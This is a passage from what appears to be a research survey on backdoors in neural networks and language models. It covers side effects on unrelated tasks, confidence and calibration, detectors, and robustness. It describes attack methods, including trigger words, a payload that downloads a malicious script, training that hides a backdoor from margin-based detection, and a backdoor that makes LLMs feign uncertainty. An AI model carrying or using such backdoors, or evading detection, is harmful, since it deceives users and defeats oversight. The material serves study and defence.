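| T5 | Positive | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| T5 | Negative | 98% | 100% | 100% |

In 11 cases, more than 90% of triggered entries received the same label, and in 17 cases more than half did. In BART and T5, this collapse onto one label was always much weaker when the payload was "positive". It is unclear why.

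The smallest shifts may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues compare triggered and clean texts within each backdoored model, but they don't report the same comparison for an encoder without a backdoor. Replacing the first word of an entry with "Trump" could change that model's answer too. In BART with the "positive" payload, the main effect of "Trump" was to raise the share of entries labeled "Office Holder" from 7.2% to 12.2%, as one might expect from the word's ordinary meaning.

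The large collapses must come from how the attacker trained the encoder, not from the word's meaning. Adding "Trump" made BERT classify most entries as "Album" when the payload was "positive" and nearly all of them as "Animal" when it was "negative", even though the trigger word and the new task were the same.

A matched clean control would also help to interpret the results on clean entries. The test set has equal numbers from each category, but the BERT model from the Animal case labeled 17.4% of clean entries "Album" and only 1.4% "Written Work". Adding up the excess for every overused label shows that the model misclassified at least 20% of clean entries. Training the encoder on film reviews may have erased much of what it had learned about other topics, and only the control could show whether the poison made this worse.

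Larger models show the effect less consistently. Zhang and colleagues also planted the "Trump" backdoor in OPT-1.3B and TinyLlama-1.1B, which each have over a billion parameters, and adapted them to ten more tasks. When OPT classified tweets by whether they described real disasters, the trigger changed an even split between the two labels to 98.8% and 1.2%. But when the models sorted cancer documents into three types, the KL divergence was only 0.003 for OPT and 0.015 for TinyLlama, so no label's share moved by more than about 4 percentage points in OPT or 9 in TinyLlama.

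*Backdoor Complications* (2026), a follow-up from CISPA, a German center for security research, found complications in three pretrained language models across 15 datasets. It reports that triggered outputs collapsed into arbitrary classes whether the attack targeted one task or several at once, so training a backdoor on several tasks doesn't automatically prevent side effects on others. CISPA also took part in *The Ripple Effect*, so this is not a fully independent confirmation.

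### Why one class takes nearly everything

The collapse makes sense if the trigger moves the encoder's output by roughly the same amount, in the same direction, for every text. Let $h(x)$ be the encoder's output for a text $x$. A simple head gives class $k$ the score $s_k(x)=w_k\cdot h(x)+b_k$, where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are numbers that the user's training sets, and the class with the highest score wins. If the trigger moves the encoder's output by a vector $v$, then

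$$s_k(x_{\text{triggered}})\approx s_k(x)+w_k\cdot v$$

Each class gets a fixed bonus, $w_k\cdot v$, whatever the text is about. Suppose "Animal" gets a bonus of 15 points and "Company" gets 5. An entry about a company will then be labeled "Animal" unless "Company" was originally ahead by more than 10 points. The shift is likely to be large because the backdoor had to make the model label even glowing film reviews negative.

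Nothing in the user's training pushes these bonuses toward sensible values, because clean texts don't contain the trigger. If clean texts hardly vary along $v$, training leaves the head's weights in that direction close to their random starting values, so the winning class is mostly random. If they do vary along $v$, the winning class may be related to the original payload.

There are signs of such a relationship. When Zhang and colleagues backdoored BERT on news topics and adapted it to the encyclopedia task, the trigger "Trump" had these effects:

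| Payload on news | Most common label on triggered entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Company | 100% |
| Sports | Athlete | 99.99% |
| World | Office Holder | 99.94% |
| Sci/Tech | Animal | 98.87% |

Zhang and colleagues see a connection in meaning for the first two but not the others, and conclude that similarity between classes is not the root cause. They seem right that similarity doesn't explain why texts collapse at all, but it probably influences which class they end up in. World news is full of politicians, and "World" led to "Office Holder" in seven of the eight combinations of encoder and trigger word. Chance also matters, since in BART the "Business" payload led to "Company" when the trigger was "Trump" and to "Plant" when it was "Bolshevik".

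There is some direct evidence that triggers move a model's internal representations in this way. Zhang and colleagues plotted BERT's final-layer outputs on three new tasks, and triggered and clean texts formed clearly separate groups. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports the same for a much larger chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the trigger "Current year: 2024". After two more backdoors with different triggers and another payload were added, the new triggered inputs landed close to the old ones. Both papers use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and distorts distances. The plots therefore show that triggered inputs are separate from clean ones, but not that they all moved by the same vector. Subtracting each clean text's output from that of its triggered version would test this directly.

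### Full fine-tuning

Many users with enough computing power train the whole model on their task, not just the head. Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder in their main experiments, so their results don't show how much of the effect would remain after full fine-tuning.

Some of the odd behavior would probably survive full fine-tuning. Clean training data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it should do little to remove the model's response to the trigger. In the orthogonality experiments described earlier, image backdoors survived 100 passes of clean training, although the task stayed the same. Full fine-tuning could still change the layers that carry the trigger's signal, or change which class the signal favors. Repeating the experiment with all the weights unfrozen would show whether the behavior persists.

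*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an image encoder whose backdoor stays dormant until the victim adapts the model. To get a particular payload after adaptation, the attacker must anticipate the type of task and the meaning of the target class well enough to collect similar data. The paper doesn't claim that the attack transfers to arbitrary unrelated tasks.

The results in *The Ripple Effect* also do not cover language models adapted by prompting. A prompted model keeps its original output layer and writes text, so it has no new head to turn the trigger's signal into an arbitrary label.

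### Images and untargeted backdoors

The effect was weaker in a test on images. Zhang and colleagues backdoored a CIFAR-10 network with an attack success rate of 99.9%, then adapted it to read house numbers. The trigger raised the share of images the network assigned to one class from 4.2% to 42.9%, but three other classes each received between 14% and 15.5%. The KL divergence was 1.05. It would be 2.30 if the trigger sent every image to one class and the ten classes were otherwise equally common. This result comes from one network and one pair of datasets, so it doesn't establish how common complications are in image models.

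A similar result on house numbers can also be deliberate. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) tests a defense against an attack that plants a backdoor in an encoder on CIFAR-10 and makes it classify house-number images with a white patch as "1", a class the attacker chose in advance.

Complications also appear when the attacker has no target class. Zhang and colleagues gave news articles containing "Trump" random wrong labels, with a poison rate of 5%. Accuracy was 92.2% on clean articles and 2.1% on triggered ones. They then adapted the encoder to three other tasks. The table sets the resulting KL divergences beside figures from their separate experiment on trigger position, which used a targeted backdoor with the same trigger word, attacked task and poison rate:

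| New task | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Gender | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Grammar | 1.06 | 0.20 |

Film reviews were the only task where the untargeted backdoor gave nearly all triggered texts (99.3%) the same label. Its low accuracy on the attacked task, classifying news into four topics, suggests why the other shifts were smaller. Accuracy on triggered texts was 2.1%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. To score that low, the model has to identify the correct topic and choose another, so the encoder's output must still carry information about the text, which a targeted backdoor can discard.

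### Who would notice

A user sees a complication only if the trigger appears in their data. A rare string such as "Quartz ledger:" may never appear, in which case the adapted model will look normal even if the trigger would make it behave strangely. Zhang and colleagues chose ordinary words as triggers because an attacker who wants to spread propaganda or shape opinion may need the backdoor to respond to a celebrity or brand that people write about.

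Even when the trigger is an ordinary word, it probably appears in too few texts to lower overall accuracy noticeably. But someone who looks up the encyclopedia entries that mention Trump will notice at once if they are all classified as "Animal". A business article classified as "Company" would attract less attention.

Training on the new task may also partly correct the odd behavior if the trigger is common. If the user's training data contains many correctly labeled texts about Trump, the new head can learn which label usually goes with the encoder's unusual output. It might then label most such texts "Office Holder", which would usually be right, and make obvious mistakes only on exceptions such as an entry about a Trump golf course.

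It's also uncertain how often the trigger would work in natural text. In the main experiments it was always the first word, but a name can appear anywhere in an article. Zhang and colleagues found complications with the trigger at the start, middle or end of a text, but they always tested it in the same position as in the poisoned data, not whether a backdoor trained with the trigger at the start also responds when the word appears later.

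Attackers may try to prevent this odd behavior. Zhang and colleagues developed a training method that suppresses most of it, and they acknowledge that the method could make backdoors harder to spot.

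## Confidence and calibration

A backdoor could change a model's confidence in its answers without changing the answers. Most classifiers give each class a probability, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. Confidence matters when people act on it, for example by accepting high-confidence answers automatically and sending the rest to a person.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 80%. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ test inputs into bins by confidence (often 15 bins) and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving fuller bins more weight:

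$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose two models give identical answers to 1,000 images and get 800 right, but differ in confidence:

| Images | Correct | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 540 (90%) | 90% | 99% |
| 400 | 260 (65%) | 65% | 90% |

Model A has an ECE of zero. Model B's is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 25 = 15.4 points. A system that accepts any answer with at least 90% confidence would let through 60 of model A's mistakes and all 200 of model B's.

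A model's accuracy puts almost no limit on its expected calibration error (ECE). *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) shows that a model with $K$ classes and accuracy $q$ can have an ECE as high as $1-q/K$. A ten-class model that is 90% accurate can therefore have an ECE as high as 91%.

ECE has weaknesses of its own. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has an ECE of zero, the best possible score, even though its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Small test sets also inflate ECE. With 1,000 questions spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 3 percentage points by chance.

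A backdoored model may be unusually confident when the trigger is present, unusually confident on clean inputs, or badly calibrated on clean inputs. Any of these can be true without the others, though people often confuse them. For instance, extra confidence on clean inputs would improve the calibration of a previously underconfident model. Good calibration on clean inputs is also weak evidence of good calibration on tampered inputs. In *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), which involves no planted backdoor, four model configurations had an ECE below 4% on clean pages and between 6.9% and 52.8% on pages with injected malicious content.

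### Confidence on triggered inputs

In *Confidence Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks with a patch trigger at increasing poison rates. Attack success and confidence on the poisoned images rose together, while confidence on clean images stayed fairly stable. When the attack success rate reached 85%, average confidence was 0.95 on poisoned images and 0.92 on clean images with the target label. The researchers then tested five attacks and three more complex variants, raising the poison rate for each until attack success passed 95%. Most poisoned images again received higher confidence than the clean ones.

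These are training images, so the results don't directly show how confident the networks would be on new triggered images. Wang, Yao and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it puts an upper bound on how much the attack can raise ordinary error. A good backdoor need not raise ordinary error at all, so the theorem adds little to the experimental evidence.

A linear model shows why a trigger can produce such high confidence. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, start from the raw score $g_c(x)$ that a model gives each class before turning scores into probabilities. The margin is the winning score minus the runner-up's. Suppose training gives every example a margin of at least $\tau$. A clean source image then favors the source class $s$ by at least $\tau$, and the same image with the trigger $v$ added favors the target class $t$ by at least $\tau$. In a linear model the scores of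 the image and the trigger simply add up, so the trigger must supply the whole difference:

$$g_t(v)-g_s(v)\ge 2\tau$$

With two classes, a margin of $m$ corresponds to a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. If $\tau=3$, the network needs only 95.3% confidence on an ordinary example, but the trigger alone would produce 99.8%.

The trigger also has to work on the poisoned image that looks most like its true class. Suppose the model favored the poisoned images' true class by 3 to 8 points before the attacker added the trigger. To give the hardest image a margin of 3 for the target class, the trigger must contribute 11 points. The same 11 points give the easiest image a margin of 8, or 99.97% confidence. An attacker could use a weaker trigger by choosing easier images. He, Xing and colleagues (2023) do this in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, poisoning images to which a clean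 model gives similar scores for the true class and the target, so that the attack changes the model less.

A trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, while images of an ordinary class, such as birds, vary in species, pose and lighting. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that a deep network therefore overfits to the trigger, which further raises the target class's score and lowers the other classes' scores.

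High confidence in the wrong label is arguably a side effect, since the attacker needs the model to output that label but doesn't need 99.9% confidence in it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor measure of this side effect, though, because it also reflects whether the attack worked. If a backdoor succeeds on 95% of triggered inputs with 99% confidence, the model is right on at most 5% of them, so its ECE on those inputs is at least about 90%.

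Language models show a similar pattern when the payload is a fixed piece of text. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using payloads such as a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. The models produced these payloads with very high confidence on consecutive tokens, whereas ordinary replies contain points where several continuations are plausible. Repetition explains this too. With 10,000 training examples, a 10% poison rate and three passes through the data, a model trains on the payload 3,000 times and on each ordinary answer only three times.

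The detector flags a reply when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. Averaged over five attacks, it caught between 94% and 99.8% of payloads, depending on the model and dataset, and wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 18.6% of clean replies. On open-ended chat, the false-alarm rate was 4% to 6%. That rate might be higher in practice, because the tests capped replies at 50 tokens and a longer reply has more chances to contain a confident run. The method also depends on the payload having fixed wording. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests produces a different answer each time, so its replies may not contain a long run of high-probability tokens.

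### Confidence on clean inputs

Wang, Yao and colleagues found that confidence on clean images was stable, which suggests that a backdoor needn't make a network much more confident on them. But those were training images with the target label, and an average can hide increases on some images and decreases on others.

*MM-BD* is about something more extreme. Its maximum-margin statistic is the largest margin that a class can reach on any possible image:

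$$r_c=\max_x\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\ne c}g_k(x)\Big]$$

To estimate the largest margin each class can reach, Wang, Xiang and colleagues start from random pixels and repeatedly adjust them to increase the margin. They do this from 30 starting points and keep the largest margin found. In a backdoored network, the target class usually reaches a much larger margin than any other class, even though the search uses neither the trigger nor any real photographs.

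The statistic shows that planting the backdoor widened the range of scores the network can give the target class, but this may have no visible effect on natural images. The images used here are synthetic, and the search can produce something that works like the trigger, so the result doesn't imply that the network is overconfident on clean photographs.

The detector compares the largest of the $K$ margins with a distribution $H_0$ fitted to the others, and raises an alarm if

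$$1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}<0.05$$

The exponent accounts for one class always having the largest margin. With ten classes, that margin must exceed about 99.4% of the fitted distribution. In the main results below, a detection counts only if the method also names the right target class.

| Dataset | False alarms on clean networks | Detection rate, by attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 30 | 77–100% |
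| CIFAR-100 | 0 of 30 | 90–100% |
| TinyImageNet (one attack) | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| German traffic signs | 3 of 30 | 73–100% |

False alarms are a particular risk on CIFAR-10 because the method has only nine other margins for estimating what is normal. A stricter threshold of 0.005 removed the false alarms but lowered average detection from 91% to 82%.

The unusually large margin depends on how well the network learned the trigger. With a clean-label attack at a 0.4% poison rate, the attack succeeded only 11% of the time and the detector caught one of ten networks. At a 25% poison rate, the attack succeeded 94% of the time and the detector caught all ten. Clean accuracy hardly differed, at 89.3% with the lower poison rate and 88.7% with the higher.

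A large margin can also have other causes. The detector raises false alarms on clean networks trained on severely imbalanced data, because one class dominates. But imbalance doesn't explain the main finding, since the detector still caught a backdoored network whose poisoned training set had exactly 4,000 images per class. An attacker who controls training can also hide the signal by penalizing the target class's margin and rewarding the others'. One such network had an attack success rate of 96.0% and went undetected, but its clean accuracy was 88.8%, compared with about 91% for ordinary backdoored networks. A single pass of this training took 642 minutes, while an entire ordinary training run took 35.

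### Labels in the neighborhood of clean inputs

*CBD*, short for "certified backdoor detector" (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), uses another statistic, local dominant probability, which depends only on predicted labels and ignores the model's confidence. For each class, the method takes one clean image that the network assigns to that class, makes 1,024 copies with random noise, and records the share of copies that receive each label. It then averages each label's share over all the images, and the largest average is the local dominant probability.

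In a four-class network where every noisy copy keeps its original label, each label's average share is 25%, so the statistic is 0.25. If a backdoor targets class 4 and noise moves 60% of the copies from each of the other three classes to it, the average share for class 4 becomes (60 + 60 + 60 + 100) / 4 = 70%, and the statistic is 0.70.

A small, noise-resistant trigger tends to have this effect. For the trigger to survive noise, the network must assign the target label to a large region around each triggered image. Because the trigger is small, each triggered image lies close to its clean version, so this region overlaps the area around the clean image.

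Clean networks fit the pattern less closely than the four-class example suggests. On house numbers, which have ten classes, they averaged about 0.44 instead of 0.10. The defender therefore trains clean networks with the same architecture as the suspect one on a small clean dataset to learn what values are normal. After discarding the highest 20% of those values as outliers, the detector caught 89% of backdoored networks on average across three datasets and three kinds of trigger. It raised no false alarms on traffic signs or house numbers, but flagged 25% of clean CIFAR-10 networks.

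The "certified" part is a guarantee that the detector will catch any backdoor whose trigger satisfies

$$\Delta<\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-s)-\Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the sampled images, $\sigma$ is the noise level, $s$ is a cutoff set using the clean networks, and $\pi$ is the lowest share of noisy triggered copies that keep the target label. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For CIFAR-10, Xiang, Xiong and Li used $\sigma=1.14$. If $s$ were 0.4 and $\pi$ were 0.95, the guarantee would cover every trigger with $\Delta$ below about 2.2.

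In tests with random triggers no larger than 0.75, the detector caught 98% of attacks on CIFAR-10, and the guarantee covered 98%. On TinyImageNet, the detector caught 72% and the guarantee covered 40%. A model that passes the test may still have a backdoor whose trigger lies outside the guaranteed range. For example, the method fails on WaNet, an attack that applies a subtle warp to each image, which noise easily disrupts.

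### Calibration on clean inputs

Direct comparisons of expected calibration error (ECE) on clean inputs between backdoored models and matched models without a backdoor are hard to find, so the effect of a backdoor on clean-input calibration is largely unmeasured. The confidence and maximum-margin results are not enough to determine this effect, because calibration depends on accuracy as well as confidence.

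Stable average confidence can be a bad sign when accuracy falls, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between the two. In one of Wang, Yao and colleagues' attacks, on 16 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy fell from 84% to 77%. They don't report average confidence on those test images, but if it stayed the same and the network was already overconfident, the gap grew by 7 points.

An analysis by Peinemann and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect little change in calibration on ordinary inputs. In it, the best possible predictor for data with a single poisoned example gives every input except that example the same class probabilities as the best predictor for the clean data. A real network only approximates this predictor, so its calibration could still change.

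Suppose a network can't detect the trigger, and 5% of the training images that look like the source class carry the target label. To minimize its training loss, the network would give all such images a 5% probability of belonging to the target class. It would then be about 5 percentage points less confident on clean source images than it should be. In a balanced ten-class test set, this would add at most about half a point to ECE, and it could lower ECE if the network was already overconfident. As with accuracy, the change in one class could be larger than the overall score shows.

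To find out whether a backdoor makes confidence more or less reliable, researchers would have to train several backdoored networks and matched controls, then compare ECE and average confidence for each class on a large clean test set. Comparing the two models' output probabilities input by input, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, can't show this.

### Backdoors designed to distort confidence

Some backdoors are designed to distort a model's confidence. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor that makes a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions appear uncertain without changing the answers themselves. A user might then distrust a model that is usually right.

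The researchers fine-tuned four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 2,000 questions, half of which contained a trigger. One part of the training loss pushed the probabilities on triggered questions toward an even split between the answer options, while the other trained the model to keep choosing its original answer. The triggers were a short string before the word "Answer:", a change from "Answer:" to "The answer is", and instructions rewritten in Shakespearean style.

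On a question with six options, a model might normally give its chosen answer a probability of 95% and each of the others 1%. After a successful attack, it might give the same answer 20% and each of the others 16%. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, would rise from 0.28 to 1.79, close to the maximum for six options. If the model is right on 80% of such questions, it would be underconfident by 60 percentage points.

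The attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth, Yi-34B, when the trigger was the short string. But Zeng and colleagues counted any increase in uncertainty as a success, so these rates don't show how large the change was. The attack also transferred to medical questions, although its success rate on Mistral-7B fell to 57.2%. Further training on 2,000 clean questions did not remove the backdoor from that model.

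The backdoor is meant to make the model uncertain on triggered questions, but the same training could also affect its confidence on clean ones. Zeng and colleagues used the model's own answers as the correct labels, even when those answers were wrong. Training on the wrong answers would tend to make the model more confident in them. They report that accuracy on clean questions stayed very close to the original model's, but this doesn't rule out overconfidence, because a model can become more confident without changing its answers.

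## Robustness to adversarial, corrupted and shifted inputs

A backdoored model can match a clean one in accuracy and confidence on ordinary test inputs and still be easier to fool with adversarial inputs, or fail sooner on noisy or unfamiliar ones.

### A shorter route to the target class

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model err. Most work on a single input, but a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one small change that works on most of them. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines the targeted kind as a change $\delta$ that satisfies

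$$N(x+\delta)=y_t,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon$$

Here $N$ is the network, $x$ is an input, $y_t$ is the attacker's target class, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation. Such perturbations exist even for networks whose training nobody has tampered with. Generic jailbreak strings are a rough counterpart for language models.

A backdoor trigger does the same job as a targeted UAP, but the attacker picks the pattern first and then trains the network to respond to it. Let $r_t$ be the size of the smallest change that moves most inputs into class $t$. If a trigger $v$ works on images from every class, then for the target class

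$$r_t\le\lVert v\rVert$$

No such limit applies to the other classes. People often describe the backdoor as a "shortcut" to the target class, which *Be Persistent* (2024) calls an informal belief. The inequality follows directly from the trigger working, but it doesn't show that the attack reduced the perturbation needed to reach the target class, since one smaller than the trigger may already have been enough before the attack.

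### Universal Soldier

Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Soldier*, turned this idea into a detector, which works as follows:

1. Collect a few clean images (300 for CIFAR-10).
2. Pick a class and start with a blank perturbation. Go through the images one at a time. If the network doesn't assign the perturbed image to the chosen class, find the smallest extra change that makes it do so, and add that change to the perturbation. Stop when the perturbation works on 60% of the images.
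3. Split the perturbation into a pattern and a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Adjust both for up to 500 steps to minimize the loss below.
4. Repeat for every class. If one class needs a much smaller perturbation than the others, flag the network and name that class as the target.

The loss in step 3 is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}(\text{output},t)-\text{SSIM}(x,x')+\lVert\text{mask}\rVert_1$$

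The first term rewards classifying images as class $t$, the second rewards a perturbed image $x'$ that looks like the original $x$, and the third penalizes a large mask.

In one CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor, the perturbation for the target class measured 4.49, against an average of 53.76 for the other nine classes. The average was 48.99 over 50 clean networks, 9.83 over 50 networks with a 2-by-2-pixel trigger, and 12.02 with a 3-by-3 trigger.

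The main tests covered 240 networks. The table compares the results with those of Neural Cleanse, the trigger-search method mentioned earlier.

| Networks | Backdoor | Flagged by Universal Soldier | Flagged by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | None | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Small patch, two sizes | 98 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | None | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
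| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Latent backdoor (4-by-4 patch) | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Different trigger for each image | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Three settings | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

The rows add up to 171 of 175 backdoored networks detected, although the paper's conclusion gives 157 of 160. Most of the advantage over Neural Cleanse comes from the attack that varies its trigger. All 45 ImageNet networks had backdoors, so the main tests compare perturbation sizes in clean and backdoored networks only on CIFAR-10. Further tests found a similar gap on handwritten digits (an average of 44.2 for clean networks, against 9.2 and 8.1 for backdoored networks with two sizes of trigger) and on German traffic signs (39.8 against 10.9 and 12.0).

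The detector made more mistakes on the traffic signs, which have 43 classes. It flagged 3 of 15 clean networks as backdoored and missed 5 of 30 backdoored ones. Xu and colleagues attribute these errors to the small sample, which had fewer than ten clean images per class, and to natural features strong enough to produce perturbations about as small as a trigger.

The search may be finding the trigger or a rough copy of it, so these results don't show that a backdoor makes a network more fragile in general. On ImageNet, the perturbation grew from 461 to 548 when the planted patch grew from 20 by 20 pixels to 25 by 25, as expected if the search was finding the trigger. If the backdoor had made the network easier to fool in general, the perturbations for the other nine classes in the CIFAR-10 example should also have been small, but their average was slightly larger than the average for clean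 networks. Because that is only one network, repeating the comparison over all 100 would be a good test.

*ProP* (2024) added large random noise to the signals passing between a network's layers and found that backdoored networks then assigned nearly every input to the target class. It attributes this to overfitting that gives the target class too much of the output space. Random noise doesn't contain the trigger, so this result is harder to explain as rediscovery of the trigger and looks like a real side effect. But the noise was large and internal, so the result is weak evidence of how backdoored networks handle ordinary noisy photographs.

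An attacker can also target every class so that no single one stands out. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives each class its own trigger, and notes that searching for anomalies class by class is poorly suited to detecting such an attack. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the triggers nearly invisible and reaches success rates of up to 91.3% across ImageNet's 1,000 classes while poisoning only 0.16% of the training data.

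### Natural backdoors in clean models

Small input changes can act like a backdoor even in a clean network. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 downloaded models with no planted backdoor for "natural backdoors". These are fixed changes, such as a patch, a photo filter or a word, that send most inputs to one wrong class. They found 315, with at least one in every model.

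A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet network assign 93.8% of 50,000 validation images to a single class. For comparison, Tao and colleagues show a planted patch from another ImageNet network that covered 4.6%. On 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, the best natural patch worked on 88% of images on average and was no larger than a typical planted one. Adding the word "tomatoes" flipped a clean film-review classifier's predictions on 90% of the test reviews.

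The total of 315 includes some changes that are not very surprising, such as covering half the image with part of a picture from another class, which worked 99.95% of the time on CIFAR-10. A subtle warp of the image worked only 31.5% of the time. But the small patches still show that a planted trigger need not be the smallest change that produces the target class. If a clean network already has a natural patch a fifth the size of the trigger, planting the trigger may not reduce $r_t$ at all.

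Natural backdoors seem to come mostly from the training data. Tao and colleagues built four of them using three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, probably because all the networks had learned the same superficial features. *BackWeak* (2025) also notes that universal adversarial perturbations often carry over from one architecture to another. One way to check a suspicious pattern is therefore to try it on an independently trained clean network. If the pattern works there too, it is only weak evidence of a planted backdoor.

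Searches for triggers can therefore succeed on models without a backdoor. Tao and colleagues ran three existing scanners on the clean models, which found 24, 53 and 65 patterns with high success rates. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reports a related failure in backdoored networks, where Neural Cleanse found near-perfect triggers for classes that the attacker had not targeted. One of these triggers, on CIFAR-10, looked like an airplane, and the network classified it as "airplane".

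Their remedy is to compare the suspect network with a repaired copy, which substitutes for the matched clean network that the defender doesn't have. The defender fine-tunes the copy on a small set of trusted images in a way meant to remove any backdoor, then searches for a pattern that fools the original but leaves the copy's answers correct. The two networks should share most of their natural weaknesses, so the search should pass over these and find the planted trigger.

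Universal Soldier partly avoids the problem by comparing classes within one network. If every class has a natural perturbation of similar size, the detector raises no alarm. It can still wrongly flag a class that is naturally much easier to reach than the rest.

### Does adversarial training make backdoors easier to plant?

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) ran the best-known experiment on adversarial robustness and backdoors. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, they studied whether making a network robust to adversarial perturbations leaves it more vulnerable to backdoors. They did not study the reverse, whether a backdoor makes a network less robust.

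Adversarial training, the usual defense against adversarial inputs, computes adversarial versions of the training images and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Researchers added a small sticker to 5% of the training examples without changing any labels, then trained two networks on this data, one normally and one adversarially.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under adversarial attack | Backdoor success |
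|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Normal | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Normal | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training still raised backdoor success at a poison rate of 1%, though the size of the increase changed. It was larger on CIFAR-10 (15.2% to 88.9%), somewhat smaller on handwritten digits (8.4% to 52.6%) and much smaller on ImageNet (0.6% to 20.8%).

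Weng and colleagues think that adversarial training pushes a network toward robust features, meaning patterns that small pixel changes can't erase, and a sticker that always comes with the same label is a very robust feature. But a trigger they regard as non-robust, which only removed the blue from a few pixels, also worked better after adversarial training (72.4% against 33.5%).

The correct labels may also matter. Some clean-label attackers distort the poisoned images to make the network rely on the trigger, and adversarial training distorts every image in much the same way.

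*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) found the opposite. Adversarial training kept backdoor success between 0% and 5% at all five poison levels tested, while with normal training the backdoor succeeded reliably even at a poison rate of 5%. As the amount of poison rose, the adversarially trained network's error on the training set climbed from 2% to 33%, but its error on clean test data stayed between 2% and 6%, so it evidently failed to learn many of the poisoned examples. This would make sense if their labels were wrong, since the network would then have to override the natural features to fit them. The trade-off may therefore hold mainly for attacks that keep the labels correct. Testing both kinds of attack with the same trigger and training settings would show whether it does.

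Neither experiment measures how a backdoor affects adversarial robustness. Every network in the table above was trained on poisoned data, so there is no clean control. The networks trained without adversarial training also scored about 0% under adversarial attack, so a backdoor could not lower their accuracy much further. A useful test would be to train adversarially robust networks with and without poisoned data, then compare their accuracy against perturbations aimed at the backdoor's target class and at other classes.

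There is slight evidence that adversarial perturbations would tend to find the backdoor. Weng and colleagues describe an earlier defense that deliberately plants a backdoor as a honeypot, which draws attacks toward adversarial examples that are easy to detect.

### Clean accuracy on corrupted images

Cameras and compression alter images even without a deliberate adversarial perturbation. CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C are standard test sets that add noise, fog, JPEG compression and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Researchers can use them to measure how accurate a backdoored network remains on corrupted images without the trigger and, separately, how often the trigger still works on corrupted images.

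*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) describes a "deferred" backdoor. The attacker plants a backdoor, then retrains some layers to suppress it, so the trigger has almost no effect when the user receives the network. If the user then fine-tunes the network, even on clean data, the backdoor can become active again.

Before that fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 with a dormant patch backdoor was 94.9% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy fell to 75.6% under the most severe JPEG compression and to 34.3% under the most severe Gaussian noise. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 27.1% under JPEG compression and to 2.7% under noise. Corruption also hurts clean networks, but Shin and Park did not test any on the corrupted images, so there is no way to tell how much of the loss, if any, is due to the backdoor.

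Few studies compare backdoored and unpoisoned networks on corrupted data. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does so for active learning, in which a deployed network helps choose which new images people should label for its next round of training. The new images were corrupted ones that the network had misclassified. The attacker added a faint wave pattern to some of them and left their labels correct. The control used the same pool of images without the pattern.

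The table gives results at a poison rate of 1%. The ranges cover four ways of choosing images and four versions of the attack.

| Dataset | Accuracy on corrupted images, no poison | Accuracy on corrupted images, with poison | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.0% | 55.3–58.2% | 20–54% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 51.0% | 49.7–53.5% | 20–35% |
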